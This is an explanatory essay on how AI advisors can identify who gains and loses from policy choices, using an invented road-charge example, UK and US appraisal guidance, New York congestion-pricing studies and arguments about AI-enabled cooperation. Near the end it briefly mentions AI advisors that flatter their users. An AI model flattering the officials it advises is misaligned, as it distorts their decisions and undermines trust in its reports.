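# How AI advisors should handle policy choices where no option benefits everyone

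## AI policy advice, gainers and losers

AI policy advice is the use of artificial intelligence to help governments and other institutions decide what to do. An AI advisor is an AI system asked to inform or recommend a decision that a person or institution makes. It may be a general chatbot such as ChatGPT or a specialised tool for officials.

Almost any significant policy leaves somebody worse off. A bypass takes traffic out of a town and puts it beside a farm. A higher pension age saves taxpayers money at the expense of people who were about to retire. People often go to an advisor, human or AI, hoping for an option that is good for everyone, but often none exists. Two fields bear on what an advisor can usefully do in such cases. Welfare economics is the study of how policies change people's well-being and how to compare those changes. Social choice theory is the study, mostly mathematical,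 of how a group can turn its members' conflicting preferences into one decision. Both fields are older than modern AI, and most of their results apply equally to human and AI advisors.

### What AI advisors do now

Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026), in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, divide policymaking into four tasks that a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) can support: collecting information, interpreting it, synthesising it and drafting the policy. They assume that none of this information processing is neutral, and they want a named person to answer for every decision a model contributes to.

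Policy Atlas, a tool from the British research and innovation foundation Nesta, mostly collects and synthesizes evidence. When an official describes a policy problem, the software searches separate databases of more than 400 million academic works and more than 20 million policy documents, screens the results, scores the strength of the evidence and returns a summary with citations. Nesta's *Putting evidence at the centre of policymaking* reports that roughly 100 people across UK government departments had piloted the tool by September 2026, and that it had supported more than 1,000 searches. These figures don't show whether the tool improved any decisions.

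*What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Policy Atlas and Kanders, 2026) describes pilots of the tool with forty users at the Department of Health and Social Care, ten at the Cabinet Office, and more in other departments. One research officer at the health department found the right kinds of evidence much faster, but needed as long as before to understand and weigh it. The developers collected this remark themselves, but it is more credible because it describes a limit of their own product. Nesta also plans a feature that compares policy options with a "do-nothing baseline", which would bring the tool much closer to giving advice about gains and losses.

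The United Arab Emirates has gone further, at least in what it has announced. The Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle with focus on foreign trade*, from June 2025, set out a plan for a national AI system to join the Cabinet as an advisory member in January 2026. In September 2026 the Cabinet approved a "Cabinet AI Advisor". The Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government* describes it as 32 specialised advisors that assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each proposal and present recommendations, but reports no results. The Cabinet also approved a system for issuing its decisions with support from the AI advisor, so there may be little difference in practice between advising and deciding.

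Leaders can use AI informally without a Cabinet resolution. Ulf Kristersson, then prime minister of Sweden, told a newspaper in 2025 that he quite often asked chatbots for a second opinion, such as what others had done and whether his government should think the complete opposite. *Sweden's prime minister uses ChatGPT. How else are governments using chatbots?* (Min, 2025) describes the backlash from critics, who objected that voters had elected Kristersson, not ChatGPT.

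Drafting only sometimes counts as advice. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with Google's Gemini model, and one employee recalled a presenter estimating that Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work. A system that only puts a settled decision into legal language is not giving advice, but writing a first draft often means settling matters that nobody has yet decided. British officials can already ask a model for a first draft of a ministerial submission, the paper in which they advise a minister. Ian Murray, a UK technology minister, said in a written answer of June 2026 that official guidance requires them to read the draft through, make sure that it is accurate and relevant, and verify its sources (Parallel Parliament, *Ministers*, 2026).

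*Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence*, a paper from the Institute for Government, a London think tank, warns that a model's draft may implicitly place some political principles above others. An official who doesn't notice will then recommend something based on assumptions that the minister rejects. Checking citations does not catch this, because the problem is how much weight the draft gives to one group's gain against another's loss.

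### The road-charge example

An invented case shows where such weights apply. A city is considering a charge for driving into its centre. Of every 100 households, 40 ride the bus, 35 are flexible drivers who can switch to a different hour, route or means of travel, and 25 drive and have no alternative, perhaps because they work night shifts where no bus runs. The city can do nothing or adopt one of three versions of the charge. The table gives the average yearly effect on a household in each group, compared with doing nothing.

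| Option | What the city does | Bus riders (40 households) | Flexible drivers (35 households) | Drivers with no alternative (25 households) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | Adopts no new policy | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Buses | Spends the revenue on buses | +$300 | −$100 | −$150 |
| Rebate | Shares the revenue out equally | +$100 | +$150 | −$200 |
| Exemptions | Exempts some drivers | +$50 | −$10 | −$25 |

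The figures combine money with a dollar value for time saved or lost. They are averages, so a household may do better or worse than its group's figure. Flexible drivers do well under Rebate because they avoid much of the charge and still collect an equal share of the revenue. Drivers with no alternative lose more under Rebate than under Buses, even though only Rebate sends them money. This is because better buses reduce congestion by taking other cars off the road, and in this city the time saved is worth more to these drivers than the rebate.

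Drivers with no alternative lose under every version of the charge, and mixing the versions does not rescue them. Suppose the city gives Buses a share *p* of the final policy, Rebate a share *q* and Exemptions a share *r*, where the shares add up to 1 and the effects scale in proportion. The yearly effect on a driver with no alternative is then

−150*p* − 200*q* − 25*r* dollars.

No share can be negative, so the result always lies between −$200 and −$25. For example, under an even split between Buses and Rebate, bus riders gain $200 and flexible drivers gain $25, but the group in the third column loses $175.

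The status quo is what happens if the city adopts no new policy, and it is the baseline for measuring gains and losses. In the table, it is the "No charge" option. The status quo includes changes that would happen anyway, such as traffic getting worse without a charge.

Gainers are people who are better off under an option than under the status quo, and losers are those who are worse off. Under Rebate, bus riders and flexible drivers gain, and drivers with no alternative lose. These labels depend on the baseline. If the city had introduced Rebate ten years ago, abolishing it would be the new policy, and the 25 households that lose under Rebate would gain from the change.

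A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. For example, retiming a traffic light would be a Pareto improvement if it made some journeys shorter and none longer. None of the three charges is a Pareto improvement on No charge, because each makes some people worse off.

The Pareto frontier is the set of options from which nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. All four options in the table are on it. No charge is best for drivers with no alternative, Buses for bus riders and Rebate for flexible drivers. Exemptions is not the best option for any group, but it is on the frontier because switching to No charge would cost each bus rider $50, and switching to Buses or Rebate would cost each driver with no alternative at least $125. A version of Buses with a wasteful billing system that cost every household a further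 $20 a year would be off the frontier, because the city could make everyone better off by dropping that system.

An advisor can therefore use the frontier to rule out wasteful policies, but none of this city's options is wasteful. Being on the frontier is also a low standard, since a policy that gave all the revenue to a relative of the mayor could meet it if every other use of the money would leave that relative worse off.

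### Benefit, agreement and acceptance

"Good for everyone" can mean that an option benefits everyone, that everyone agrees to it, or that everyone accepts the procedure used to choose it. Any one of these can be true when the other two are false, but people easily confuse them, and a fluent summary can mix them in a single sentence.

In the traffic light example, the new timing saves some households a few minutes a week and leaves nobody worse off, so for practical purposes it is good for all. It still lacks both general agreement and an accepted procedure. Some residents oppose it because they distrust the forecast or resent that the richest district saves the most time, and others object that the transport director changed the timing without telling the council.

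Now suppose that each of the 100 households, asked separately, says it backs Exemptions. The drivers with no alternative know it will cost them $25 a year, but they support it for the sake of other people's children who walk to school along the main road. The flexible drivers accept their $10 cost for the same reason. Everyone supports the policy, although 60 of the 100 households lose from it. If the mayor chose it at a private dinner with taxi companies, some supporters may still say that no city should make decisions that way.

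Many economists define being better off as getting what one prefers, so they could object that a driver who knowingly backs Exemptions is not a loser. This definition is useful mainly because it stops an advisor from overruling people about their own lives, but it leaves no way to describe a sacrifice. Amartya Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, used the word "commitment" for choices that people make on principle while expecting to be personally worse off, and argued that economics needs room for them. The definition also causes a practical problem, because drivers who backed Exemptions on the basis of a wrong forecast would count as better off without having benefited. It is better for an advisor to report the $25 and the drivers' support separately.

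People can also accept a procedure without gaining from its result or agreeing with it. Suppose everyone in the city thinks a referendum should settle the choice between Rebate and No charge. If households vote for the option that leaves them with more money, 75 choose Rebate and 25 choose No charge. The 25 lose $200 a year each and still think the policy is bad, but they accept that the vote binds them. Much of democratic politics consists of people accepting results like this. A referendum is one example of an aggregation rule, which is any procedure that turns many people's preferences or welfare into one ranking or choice.

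The complaint against Kristersson was procedural in this sense. His critics objected to a chatbot having a say in how to run the country, and their objection would apply even if all its suggestions had been good for every Swede.

The three claims also need different evidence. To show that an option benefits everyone, an advisor needs a forecast of its effects on each group. To show that the people affected agree to the option, someone has to ask them, because even a good forecast does not show what they would agree to. To show that they accept the way of choosing, someone has to ask them about that.

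### False consensus

False consensus is an impression that everyone agrees or benefits, which the people concerned would not confirm. A briefing on Rebate might say, "Residents support a charge that leaves households better off." Twenty-five of every 100 households would dispute both the support and the benefit. They could accept the sentence "Seventy-five of 100 households gain and 25 lose." An advisor can test a claim by showing it to the people it describes and asking whether it is true.

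An AI summary can give a false impression without anyone intending it. AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that studies the social effects of automated systems, gives the example of an official who asks a chatbot to summarise a complex policy area. The model's training and the phrasing of the question both affect what the summary leaves out and what it presents as "consensus". The official cannot easily tell from the summary what is missing.

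*AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Turobov and Coyle, 2026) shows one place where views could disappear. It compares four ways of finding the themes in 63 United Nations documents about AI. In one, a script sent each document to a GPT model with fixed instructions and produced 57 overlapping themes. Two further passes reduced these to nine, using criteria the researchers wrote. They conclude that whoever writes the criteria decides which themes exist. The model dates from 2024, but that matters little here, because people would still have to decide who should write the criteria for a better model.

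A consultation could include a step like Turobov and Coyle's reduction of 57 themes to nine, although they were not studying public opinion. Suppose the city ran the same kind of script on residents' letters about the road charge. A rule for merging small themes into large ones could turn "I have no other way to get to work" into "concerns about cost". The briefing would then describe residents as complaining about prices and omit the group that cannot avoid paying, even though every quotation behind the theme was genuine.

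Psychologists use a similar phrase, the false consensus effect, for something else. Lee Ross and colleagues named the effect in 1977 to describe how people tend to see their own choices and opinions as more common than people who chose differently do. In one of their experiments, they asked students to walk around campus wearing a large advertising board. Both those who agreed and those who refused tended to think that most others would make the same choice they had.

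The false consensus effect is a bias in a person's estimate of other people's views, whereas false consensus in policy advice is a fault in the picture the advice gives. Either can occur alone. A flexible driver who likes Rebate may overestimate its popularity without seeing any briefing, and a merging rule can erase a minority even when nobody has misjudged public opinion. The two can also reinforce each other. A mayor who favours Rebate and already supposes that most people do has little reason to question a summary that reports broad support.

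## Work out who gains, who loses and by how much

An analyst calculating a table like the one for the road charge can overlook a group of people at almost every step without writing anything false. The usual order is to fix the baseline, list the affected groups, choose how many years to count, estimate the effects on each group and state how uncertain each estimate is. Several of the rules below come from the UK government's *Green Book* (2026), the manual that British departments must follow when they appraise proposals for significant public spending.

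### Fix the baseline

British officials call the baseline "business as usual". It is a forecast, so an analyst who makes it too gloomy makes any new policy look good. Suppose the city's analyst assumed, without good evidence, that delays would cost each driver with no alternative another $150 a year unless the city brought in a charge. These drivers' calculated loss under Buses would then fall from $150 to zero, and the briefing would no longer count 25 households as losers.

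This is hard to notice in a table that sets the baseline to zero, as the road-charge table does for ease of reading. Under the Green Book, officials should avoid setting the baseline to zero and usually show costs and benefits in absolute terms, including those of business as usual. A reader can then compare the forecast for No charge with actual traffic over the past few years.

### List the affected groups

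Analysts who follow the Green Book count effects on all UK residents and normally leave out visitors and potential residents. The road-charge table covers only households in the city, which is narrower. It omits a nurse who drives in from the next town and a family that will move to the city in 2035. Neither can vote in the city's elections, and the family will not respond to a consultation on the charge because they don't know about it.

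Consultations are a good way to find groups that an analyst has not thought of. *Americans meet congestion pricing* (2026) examines claims about fairness in roughly 8,300 public comments on New York City's charge for driving into the busiest part of Manhattan. But people can only comment on effects they foresee, and some effects reach people who never drive. *A Price to Enter* (Xiao and Takayama, 2025) uses sales and rental records to study homes around the edge of the New York zone. After the city announced the policy, home prices inside the zone fell by about 3.3% and rents by 3%, although the effect weakened over time. So a landlord in the zone may lose and a tenant who moves in the following year may gain, even if neither owns a car.

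An analyst who listed only the people who pay the charge would miss both of them. If every row in the table describes people who already live in the area and use the road, someone has probably been left out. A row marked "not estimated" is better than no row, because readers can see the gap and ask about it.

### Split groups whose members fare differently

A complete list can still hide people inside a group. Under Buses, the 25 drivers with no alternative lose $150 a year on average, but 20 of them lose $50 and five lose $550:

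(20 × $50 + 5 × $550) ÷ 25 = $3,750 ÷ 25 = $150.

No household in the group loses $150. The 20 might drive into the centre only occasionally, while the five drive in every working day. The next table shows the same policy at four levels of detail.

| Level of detail | Average yearly effect of Buses on a household |
|---|---|
| All 100 households together | Gain of $47.50 |
| Gainers and losers | 40 gain $300, 60 lose about $121 |
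| Three groups | 40 gain $300, 35 lose $100, 25 lose $150 |
| Four groups | 40 gain $300, 35 lose $100, 20 lose $50, 5 lose $550 |

Every row is correct, but a mayor could easily make a different decision after reading the last one. A loss of $150 is less than $3 a week, but a loss of $550 is more than $10 a week, which may matter a good deal to someone on a night-shift wage. The five are 5% of households and bear 38% of all losses. The median would obscure their losses even more than the mean does, because the middle driver of the 25 loses only $50.

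To find out whether some households fare much worse than their group's average, a reader can ask the analyst for the largest loss in each group and the number of households that lose more than, say, $300. If the analyst cannot answer, they probably calculated only group averages.

### Choose the time horizon

The standard horizons in the Green Book are 60 years for infrastructure, 30 for refurbishing buildings, and 10 for regulations and most other proposals. A short horizon leaves out people who bear costs later, such as the residents who will have to replace the buses, while a long one can hide people who lose early. If the charge started at once and the new buses came two years later, some people would spend two years paying more with no better way to travel, but their loss would barely change a 60-year total. Year-by-year figures for each group would show it.

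Analysts also discount future effects, which means that they count a benefit for less the later it arrives. With a yearly discount rate of *r*, a benefit of $1,000 in *t* years counts today as

$1,000 ÷ (1 + *r*)<sup>*t*</sup>.

The British government confirmed in its October 2026 Budget that it would cut its headline discount rate from 3.5% to 3%, according to the University of York (2026), which employs one of the two leaders of the review behind the change. The cut raises the present value of a $1,000 benefit 30 years away from $356 to $412. At 7%, one of the two rates in current US guidance, the same benefit is worth $131. People who will live in the city in 2056 seldom have their own row in a table of gains and losses, so the discount rate largely determines how much they count, and a briefing that gives a long-run total without the rate leaves out that judgement.

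### Estimate the effects in money and in kind

The Green Book recommends describing effects in money where possible, otherwise in other numbers, and otherwise in words. Effects described in money need care when they include transfers, which are payments such as taxes and grants that make one person poorer and another equally richer. Much of a road charge, for example, is a transfer from drivers to the city. The two sides cancel in a total for society, so an analyst who leaves them out also leaves out the largest cost to a driver. British officials may omit transfers from the total, but they must include them when they show which groups end up better or worse off.

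*Fuel tax loss in a world of electric mobility* (2024) simulates a congestion fee in a metropolitan region. The fee makes travellers worse off by about €191 million a year and raises €784 million, a net gain for society of €593 million. All of that gain is in the revenue, so reporting only the net figure would hide the fact that the average traveller is worse off until somebody decides who receives the money.

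People who give up a journey are also easy to miss. A driver who stops visiting a friend in the centre pays no charge and sits in no traffic, so the loss doesn't show up in toll receipts or traffic speeds. *Public transit gains and spatially uneven travel demand changes* (2026) suggests that if many travellers in New York cancel trips, the city may have made its roads faster by reducing access to its centre. To account for this, an analysis needs a figure for trips that no longer happen.

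To convert time into money, *Evaluating congestion pricing schemes using agent-based passenger and freight microsimulation* (2023) assumes that the value of people's time rises with their income, which is standard practice when better data are lacking. Under this assumption, an hour's delay to a cleaner is valued at less than an hour's delay to a lawyer, even if it makes the cleaner late to collect a child from nursery. An AI advisor should therefore report the minutes gained and lost alongside the dollar amounts.

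Some effects are never given a monetary value. Chikish, Colman and colleagues (2026) found in *Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time* that New York's congestion charge improved emergency medical response, a benefit that cost-benefit analyses of such charges leave out. The omission hides the gains to people in medical emergencies, who may never have thought they had a stake in traffic policy.

### State the uncertainty for each group

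The simplest method in the Green Book is to give a central estimate and a range around it. A single range for the city's net gain is of little use to a driver with no alternative, because that driver's own loss may be much more or less certain than the total.

Even a range for the right group can mislead. Suppose the city surveys 25 randomly chosen drivers with no alternative. Losses in this group average $150, with a standard deviation (a measure of how far losses are from the average) of $200. The survey's margin of error is about 2 × $200 ÷ √25, or $80, so the report gives a loss of between $70 and $230. Neither the $50 loss nor the $550 loss falls in that range, because it describes only how well the analyst knows the average. A bigger survey would narrow the range, but the drivers who lose $550 would still lose eleven times as much as the others.

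Small groups can also drop out of the data by chance. The five are 5% of all households, and a random survey of 40 households in a large city with the same share would have a 13% chance (0.95<sup>40</sup>) of including none like them. Advisors can catch this by checking how many people from each group an estimate is based on.

### What official guidance requires

Under the Green Book, British officials must do more analysis when distributional effects are larger. If the effects are insignificant, officials should still tell decision makers about them and their likely scale. If the effects are significant, officials should estimate the benefits and costs to each group, which they can do in simple money terms. If the effects are highly significant, or redistribution is an aim of the policy, officials should also estimate the effects on each group's welfare. They may apply distributional weights,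 which set how much a given sum counts for one group relative to another, but they must also show the unweighted figures.

This system's weak point is that officials have to judge how large the effects are before fully measuring them. With only the three-group figures for Buses, they could reasonably call a $150 loss modest and stop before finding the five households that lose $550.

The current edition of the Green Book, from February 2026, lists the distribution of costs and benefits among the factors in value for money. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 One year on* (2026) explains that officials may no longer judge value for money by a single benefit-cost ratio. Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger* welcomes a stronger emphasis on distributional consequences, while London Datastore's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review* finds no major new guidance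 on analysing them. They can both be right, because the subject has become more prominent while the methods have stayed much the same.

Circular A-4 is the White House Office of Management and Budget's guide for US federal agencies on analysing regulations. Its 2003 version asks for a separate description of how costs and benefits fall on different groups. A November 2023 revision added fuller guidance on distribution and allowed agencies to use distributional weights. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the revision covered proposed rules from March 2024 and the remaining final rules from January 2025, and the office rescinded it in February 2025. The 2003 version is in force as of late 2026. *Guidance Is Not Enough*, published after the rescission, reports that the office had not rescinded a similar 2023 revision of Circular A-94, which covers federal spending.

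In November 2026 Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center criticized the restored rules, arguing that the cost-benefit analysis the White House requires is of little use for many tax and benefit rules. *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (Speck 2026) quotes their complaint that the method sets aside transfers even though transfers are the reason for such rules. An AI advisor that followed this method closely could produce a correct analysis of a benefit cut that leaves out the people who lose the benefit.

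### New York's congestion charge

New York began charging vehicles to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street on 5 January 2025. NBER's *Impact of New York City's Congestion Pricing Program* lists a charge of $9 for each day a car enters during peak hours, between $14.40 and $21.60 for trucks and buses, and smaller charges for taxi and rideshare trips.

In *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2025) used Google Maps traffic data to measure the effects of the charge. They compared the city with a synthetic control, which combines data from places without the policy to estimate what would have happened without the charge. Speeds in the zone rose by 11%. Roads outside the zone also got faster, especially those that drivers use to reach it. Uncharged trips vastly outnumber charged ones, so most of the total benefit to drivers came from small time savings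 on uncharged trips.

The researchers also compared neighbourhoods by income. Median household income ranged from about $44,500 in the poorest fifth of neighbourhoods to $182,000 in the richest, and the poorest fifth had, if anything, the largest speed gains, according to a summary by the Public Policy Institute (2025) in Portugal. An earlier summary, *Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*, reports no significant difference by income. Either result is evidence against the fear that only rich areas would get faster roads.

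This is good evidence about traffic but weaker evidence about who lost, because a neighbourhood's average speed combines people who drive free on a quicker road with people who pay $9 a day. According to the earlier summary, travel times on trips to and within the zone fell by about 8%. At that rate, someone who drives an hour each way saves a little under ten minutes a day. Counting just the charge and the time saved, that driver gains only if they value their time at more than about $56 an hour. Many people value their time at less, and they lose unless the city's use of the revenue makes up the difference.

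Supporters of the charge often reply that the people who pay it are well off. Streetsblog's *What a Surprise, Hochul's Congestion Pricing Pause Helps Rich Suburban Drivers* gives a median income of $169,000 for people who commute into the zone by car from the Long Island suburbs, against $114,000 for those who commute by public transport. But a median only describes the typical driver, and a minority of drivers could still be poor and lose heavily, like the five in the road-charge example.

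Other possible losers live outside the zone. Inside Climate News' *New York's Congestion Pricing Could Worsen Traffic in Poor Neighborhoods* reported fears about truck traffic in the South Bronx when the charge began. Cook and colleagues' slides, *The Short(ish)-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*, report little effect on air quality inside the zone, but that result does not show whether the South Bronx is worse off.

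In *Distributional welfare impacts and compensatory transit strategies under NYC congestion pricing* (October 2025), Ren, Ji and Chow still described the charge's distributional effects as understudied. To identify the groups and areas it affected most, they modelled synthetic trips, which are computer-generated journeys meant to resemble real ones, and adjusted the model to fit actual traffic counts. So even for one of the most closely watched policies in the country, much of the account of who loses comes from a model, although the speeds were measured.

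### What AI can add

AI can speed up much of this work. With household data, an AI advisor could recalculate the effects of Buses for hundreds of groupings and flag any in which somebody loses more than $300. It could also help build simulations like the one in *Evaluating congestion pricing schemes using agent-based passenger and freight microsimulation*, which computes a gain or loss for each simulated traveller before describing what the winners and losers have in common. Calculating individual effects first suits the road-charge example because nobody has to guess in advance that the five exist.

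However, dividing households into finer groups soon leaves too few in each to measure losses reliably. Ten yes-or-no questions (does the household have children, does anyone work nights, and so on) create up to 1,024 groups, and a survey of 1,000 households would average about one per group. An AI that searches all these groups will find some large losses that are due only to chance, so the city should check any group the AI flags against fresh data.

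Language models can also play the people in a simulation. In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) gave up to 100 simulated workers skills and backgrounds based on US census data. Each worker chose how many hours to work, while another AI agent proposed tax rates and adjusted them to raise a measure of social welfare. The simulation produced tax schedules that scored higher on this measure than a standard formula from tax economics. Simulated teachers stayed satisfied over a wide range of working hours, while entrepreneurs became dissatisfied beyond 50 hours a week, when they faced higher tax rates.

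This is a cheap way for a city to get ideas about who might object to a policy. It is weak evidence about real people, because the researchers built much of the result into the setup. One of their example descriptions is of an entrepreneur for whom higher taxes "feel like a punishment for success", so we should expect such a worker to dislike them. They also chose the welfare measure, which divides each worker's well-being by that worker's income and so gives poorer workers more weight. The study used a small model from 2024, but results from a stronger model would still depend on these choices.

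A model also cannot supply facts that nobody has collected. If the city has never asked night-shift workers how often they drive into the centre, an AI can estimate the answer from other cities. The estimate may be right, but in a table it will look the same as a measurement. The advisor should mark each figure as measured, modelled or assumed, so that the city can see where it would learn more from phoning a few drivers than from running another simulation.

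People also have to choose the groups. An AI can report that the five lose $550 each, but the city has to decide whether the table lists them in a separate row or includes them in an average of $150, and both versions are accurate.

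## Search for an option that leaves nobody worse off

Drivers with no alternative lose under all three versions of the road charge and under every mixture of them, but they might not lose under every policy the city could adopt. An AI advisor should look for a design that leaves nobody worse off before concluding from the table that somebody has to lose.

### Widen the set of options

The advisor's most direct method is to work out what causes each group's loss and look for a version of the policy without that cause. Night-shift workers in the city lose because they pay to drive at hours when no bus runs, which suggests either adding a night bus or charging only while buses are running. Suppose the city examines both and finds that some of the 25 households would still lose, because the night bus would miss several of the workers' streets and many shifts end after the morning charge has begun.

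The advisor can also go back to the purpose of the policy. If the city mainly wants faster traffic, a charge is only one way to get it. *High-occupancy Toll Lanes*, a 2020 discussion paper by the economist Hall, compares tolls with higher parking prices, limits on car permits and traffic lights that let one or two vehicles at a time onto a highway. These alternatives also have weaknesses. San Francisco's parking reforms, for example, helped drivers find spaces faster but did not measurably reduce congestion.

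An AI can propose hundreds of designs in an afternoon, but some will look good only by chance, as some household groups do in a large search. Suppose it proposes 100 designs, each of which would cost drivers with no alternative $25 a year. If its forecast errors are independent and have a standard deviation of $25, about 16 of the designs will appear to cost these drivers nothing. A promising design therefore needs the same check against fresh data.

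### Trade across issues

Two groups that disagree on every issue can still both gain from a trade if they care most about different issues. Suppose a council for two villages, Riverside and Hilltop, is considering two changes. The table gives the average yearly effect on a household.

| Change | Riverside | Hilltop |
|---|---|---|
| Move the bus stop to Hilltop | −$10 | +$60 |
| Move the library to Riverside | +$50 | −$20 |
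| Make both changes | +$40 | +$40 |

Each change makes one village worse off, so a council that refused to harm either village and considered the changes at separate meetings would reject both. Adopting both changes leaves both villages $40 better off, because each gives up the thing it values less. If both villages cared far more about the bus stop than the library, the village that lost the stop would be worse off overall and the trade would fail.

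These are averages, so a Riverside household that takes the bus and never borrows a book is still worse off. A third village that had to help pay for the moves would lose too, and an advisor who modelled only the two parties to the deal would miss that loss.

Trades are harder to find for the road charge. The 25 households have little in common except that they have no alternative, so another decision that pleases one of them may do nothing for the rest. A new clinic might more than compensate a patient who needs it every week, but it wouldn't compensate a baker who is never ill.

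### Phase the change in

Delaying a reform gives people time to adapt, for instance by changing jobs or by replacing a car only when it wears out. It can also exploit differences in how much people care about the future. *Countering the Power of Vested Interests* (Stiglitz, 2017) suggests that reformers who expect lasting benefits could accept a ten-year wait, while opponents who heavily discount the future would feel they lose little.

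Suppose the city postpones Buses for ten years. A supporter who discounts at 3% values each year's benefit at 74% of what it would have been worth without the delay. A driver with no alternative who discounts at 10% counts a $150 loss in ten years as about $58 today. This difference in discount rates makes agreement easier, but the driver still loses, because delay alone can shrink a loss but can't turn it into a gain.

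The order of the steps also matters. If the city borrowed against future revenue, it could run the new buses before anyone paid the charge. Some governments go further and apply a new rule only to newcomers. This protects everyone who could vote against the rule but moves the loss to people such as the family that will arrive in 2035. An advisor should therefore not record it as a policy without losers.

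### Agree while the outcome is uncertain

Some deals are possible only while nobody knows who will need them. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a policy against lightning, but only before it strikes. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, applies this idea to rivalry between countries. It describes a scenario in which the United States and China each control 10 units of resources and have an even chance of winning an AI race. The winner would control 10,000 units and the loser 1.

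Forethought assumes that the value each side places on an outcome rises with the logarithm of its resources. Each side therefore values the gamble as much as a guaranteed √(10,000 × 1) = 100 units, far less than the 5,000 it would get by agreeing to an even split. In this model, both sides prefer an even split as long as neither has more than about a 92% chance of winning, but once the race is over, the winner has nothing to gain from sharing.

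This is an expected gain. The country that would have won ends up with 5,000 units instead of 10,000 and may come to regret the agreement. People can also sign away things they do not understand. Forethought recounts that Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares of national wealth in the 1990s, and most sold them almost at once for very little. Possible safeguards include a cap on how much anyone can commit and a date for reopening the terms. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959, for example, provided for a review after 30 years.

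A related kind of deal relies on the two sides having different beliefs. Businesses may oppose a limit on carbon emissions because they fear that permits will become very expensive, while environmentalists think this won't happen. Stiglitz proposes a clause under which the government issues more permits if the price passes a set level. Environmentalists who trust their forecast expect to give up almost nothing by agreeing. But both sides feel better off partly because each thinks the other is wrong, so the advisor should point out that the environmentalists will be disappointed if the price passes that level.

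None of this helps much with the road charge. A cap on future increases might calm drivers who expect the charge to double, but it wouldn't reduce the forecast losses. And by the time a city has a table of gainers and losers, the drivers with no alternative already know they are among the losers.

### The case that AI will make mutual gains common

Some researchers think that capable AI will make such searches succeed much more often. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, uses the word "Paretotopian" for futures in which almost everyone is better off than today and almost nobody is worse off. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024), he considers what would happen if AI expanded the world's resources a thousandfold. Half of that total would be so much more than anyone has now that fighting for 90% would hardly seem worth the trouble. Rivals would care most about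 ensuring that the growth happened and that they got a substantial share.

Drexler's *Coercive Cooperation* argues that great powers don't already cooperate because they don't know what AI makes feasible, their institutions are built around winning, and they distrust each other. It assigns two powers a payoff of 95 each if both choose defensive security. If only one seeks domination, that power gets 100 and the other gets −100. Even a power certain of its rival's restraint would gain 5 by seeking domination, so the proposal depends on each side being able to check what the other is building. Drexler expects AI to help by verifying military capabilities without exposing legitimate secrets.

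Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, puts more weight on advice. Suppose every government has an AI advisor that it trusts for good reason, and the advisors use reliable methods that let them trust one another's reasoning. If an uncontrolled race to build more powerful AI endangered everybody, the advisors would all say so, and each government would know that the others were hearing the same thing. Goldhaber thinks this could turn an adversarial game into a cooperative one.

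This argument is persuasive when rivals fight because they misunderstand their situation, but when their interests really conflict, shared knowledge can make the conflict clearer. If all 100 households in the city had the same accurate forecast, the drivers with no alternative would oppose Rebate more confidently. Goldhaber also lists reasons for doubt, including advisors that flatter their users, developers with a commercial interest in the answer, and the difficulty of checking whether advice is wise.

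Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes possible tools for finding and keeping agreements. In one sketch, an AI facilitator interviews between 3 and 300 people separately, maps where they disagree and revises a proposal as they object to it. In another, AI agents bargain for their owners through a neutral mediator that can receive private information without passing it on. Other sketches describe systems that settle disputes cheaply or check that people are keeping a deal without revealing their secrets.

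People miss many good deals because looking for them takes too long or means revealing too much, and these tools address both problems. But a driver who would lose $50 can tell a mediator that the loss is $500 and hope for better terms. Forethought accepts that no mediator can remove every incentive to mislead it without giving up many good deals, and that the security needed for high-stakes negotiations does not yet exist. It also warns that the same tools could help a small group plan a coup or help companies fix prices, a deal in which every company gains and customers pay more.

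### Whether growth removes the reason to fight

Drexler's argument about resources can be checked with a short calculation. Like Forethought, he uses logarithmic utility, under which doubling what a party has always adds the same amount. A party with a share *s* of total resources *Q* has utility

ln(*sQ*) = ln *s* + ln *Q*.

Moving from a 50% share to a 90% share adds ln 0.9 − ln 0.5 = ln 1.8 ≈ 0.59. The total *Q* cancels out, so the move adds the same amount after thousandfold growth as with no growth. The growth itself adds ln 1,000 ≈ 6.91, much more than 0.59, but a party choosing between half and 90% of the larger total gets that 6.91 either way.

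The claim that greed loses its appeal therefore also requires that doubling an income matter less at higher incomes, as Drexler concedes in a footnote. Someone who receives $100,000 a year would probably care much more about doubling it than about getting $200 million instead of $100 million, although the logarithmic model treats the two as equal. Drexler adds that people must face one large decision and judge it from their current position. If growth comes gradually and the parties renegotiate, each negotiation starts from a new position and the temptation can return.

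Satiation would also make a larger share less tempting after growth. If utility were −1/*Q*, for example, it would approach a ceiling as resources grew, and moving from 50% to 90% of them would be worth 0.89 without growth and less than 0.001 after thousandfold growth. This may describe a person's own consumption fairly well, but it is less convincing for a state that wants to outspend its rival or a movement that sees a use for every additional star. If utility rose in proportion to resources, the same growth would make the gain from the larger share a thousand times greater.

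Drexler's better argument is that a fight could destroy the growth. Suppose a party can either accept half of the larger total or try to seize 90% of it. If the attempt fails, the party is left with the half of the original total it started with. The next table shows how likely failure must be, assuming logarithmic utility, before the attempt stops being worthwhile.

| Growth in total resources | Utility from growth at a 50% share | Extra utility from a 90% share | Chance of failure that cancels the temptation |
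|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.41 | 0.59 | 59% |
| 1,000 times | 6.91 | 0.59 | 8% |

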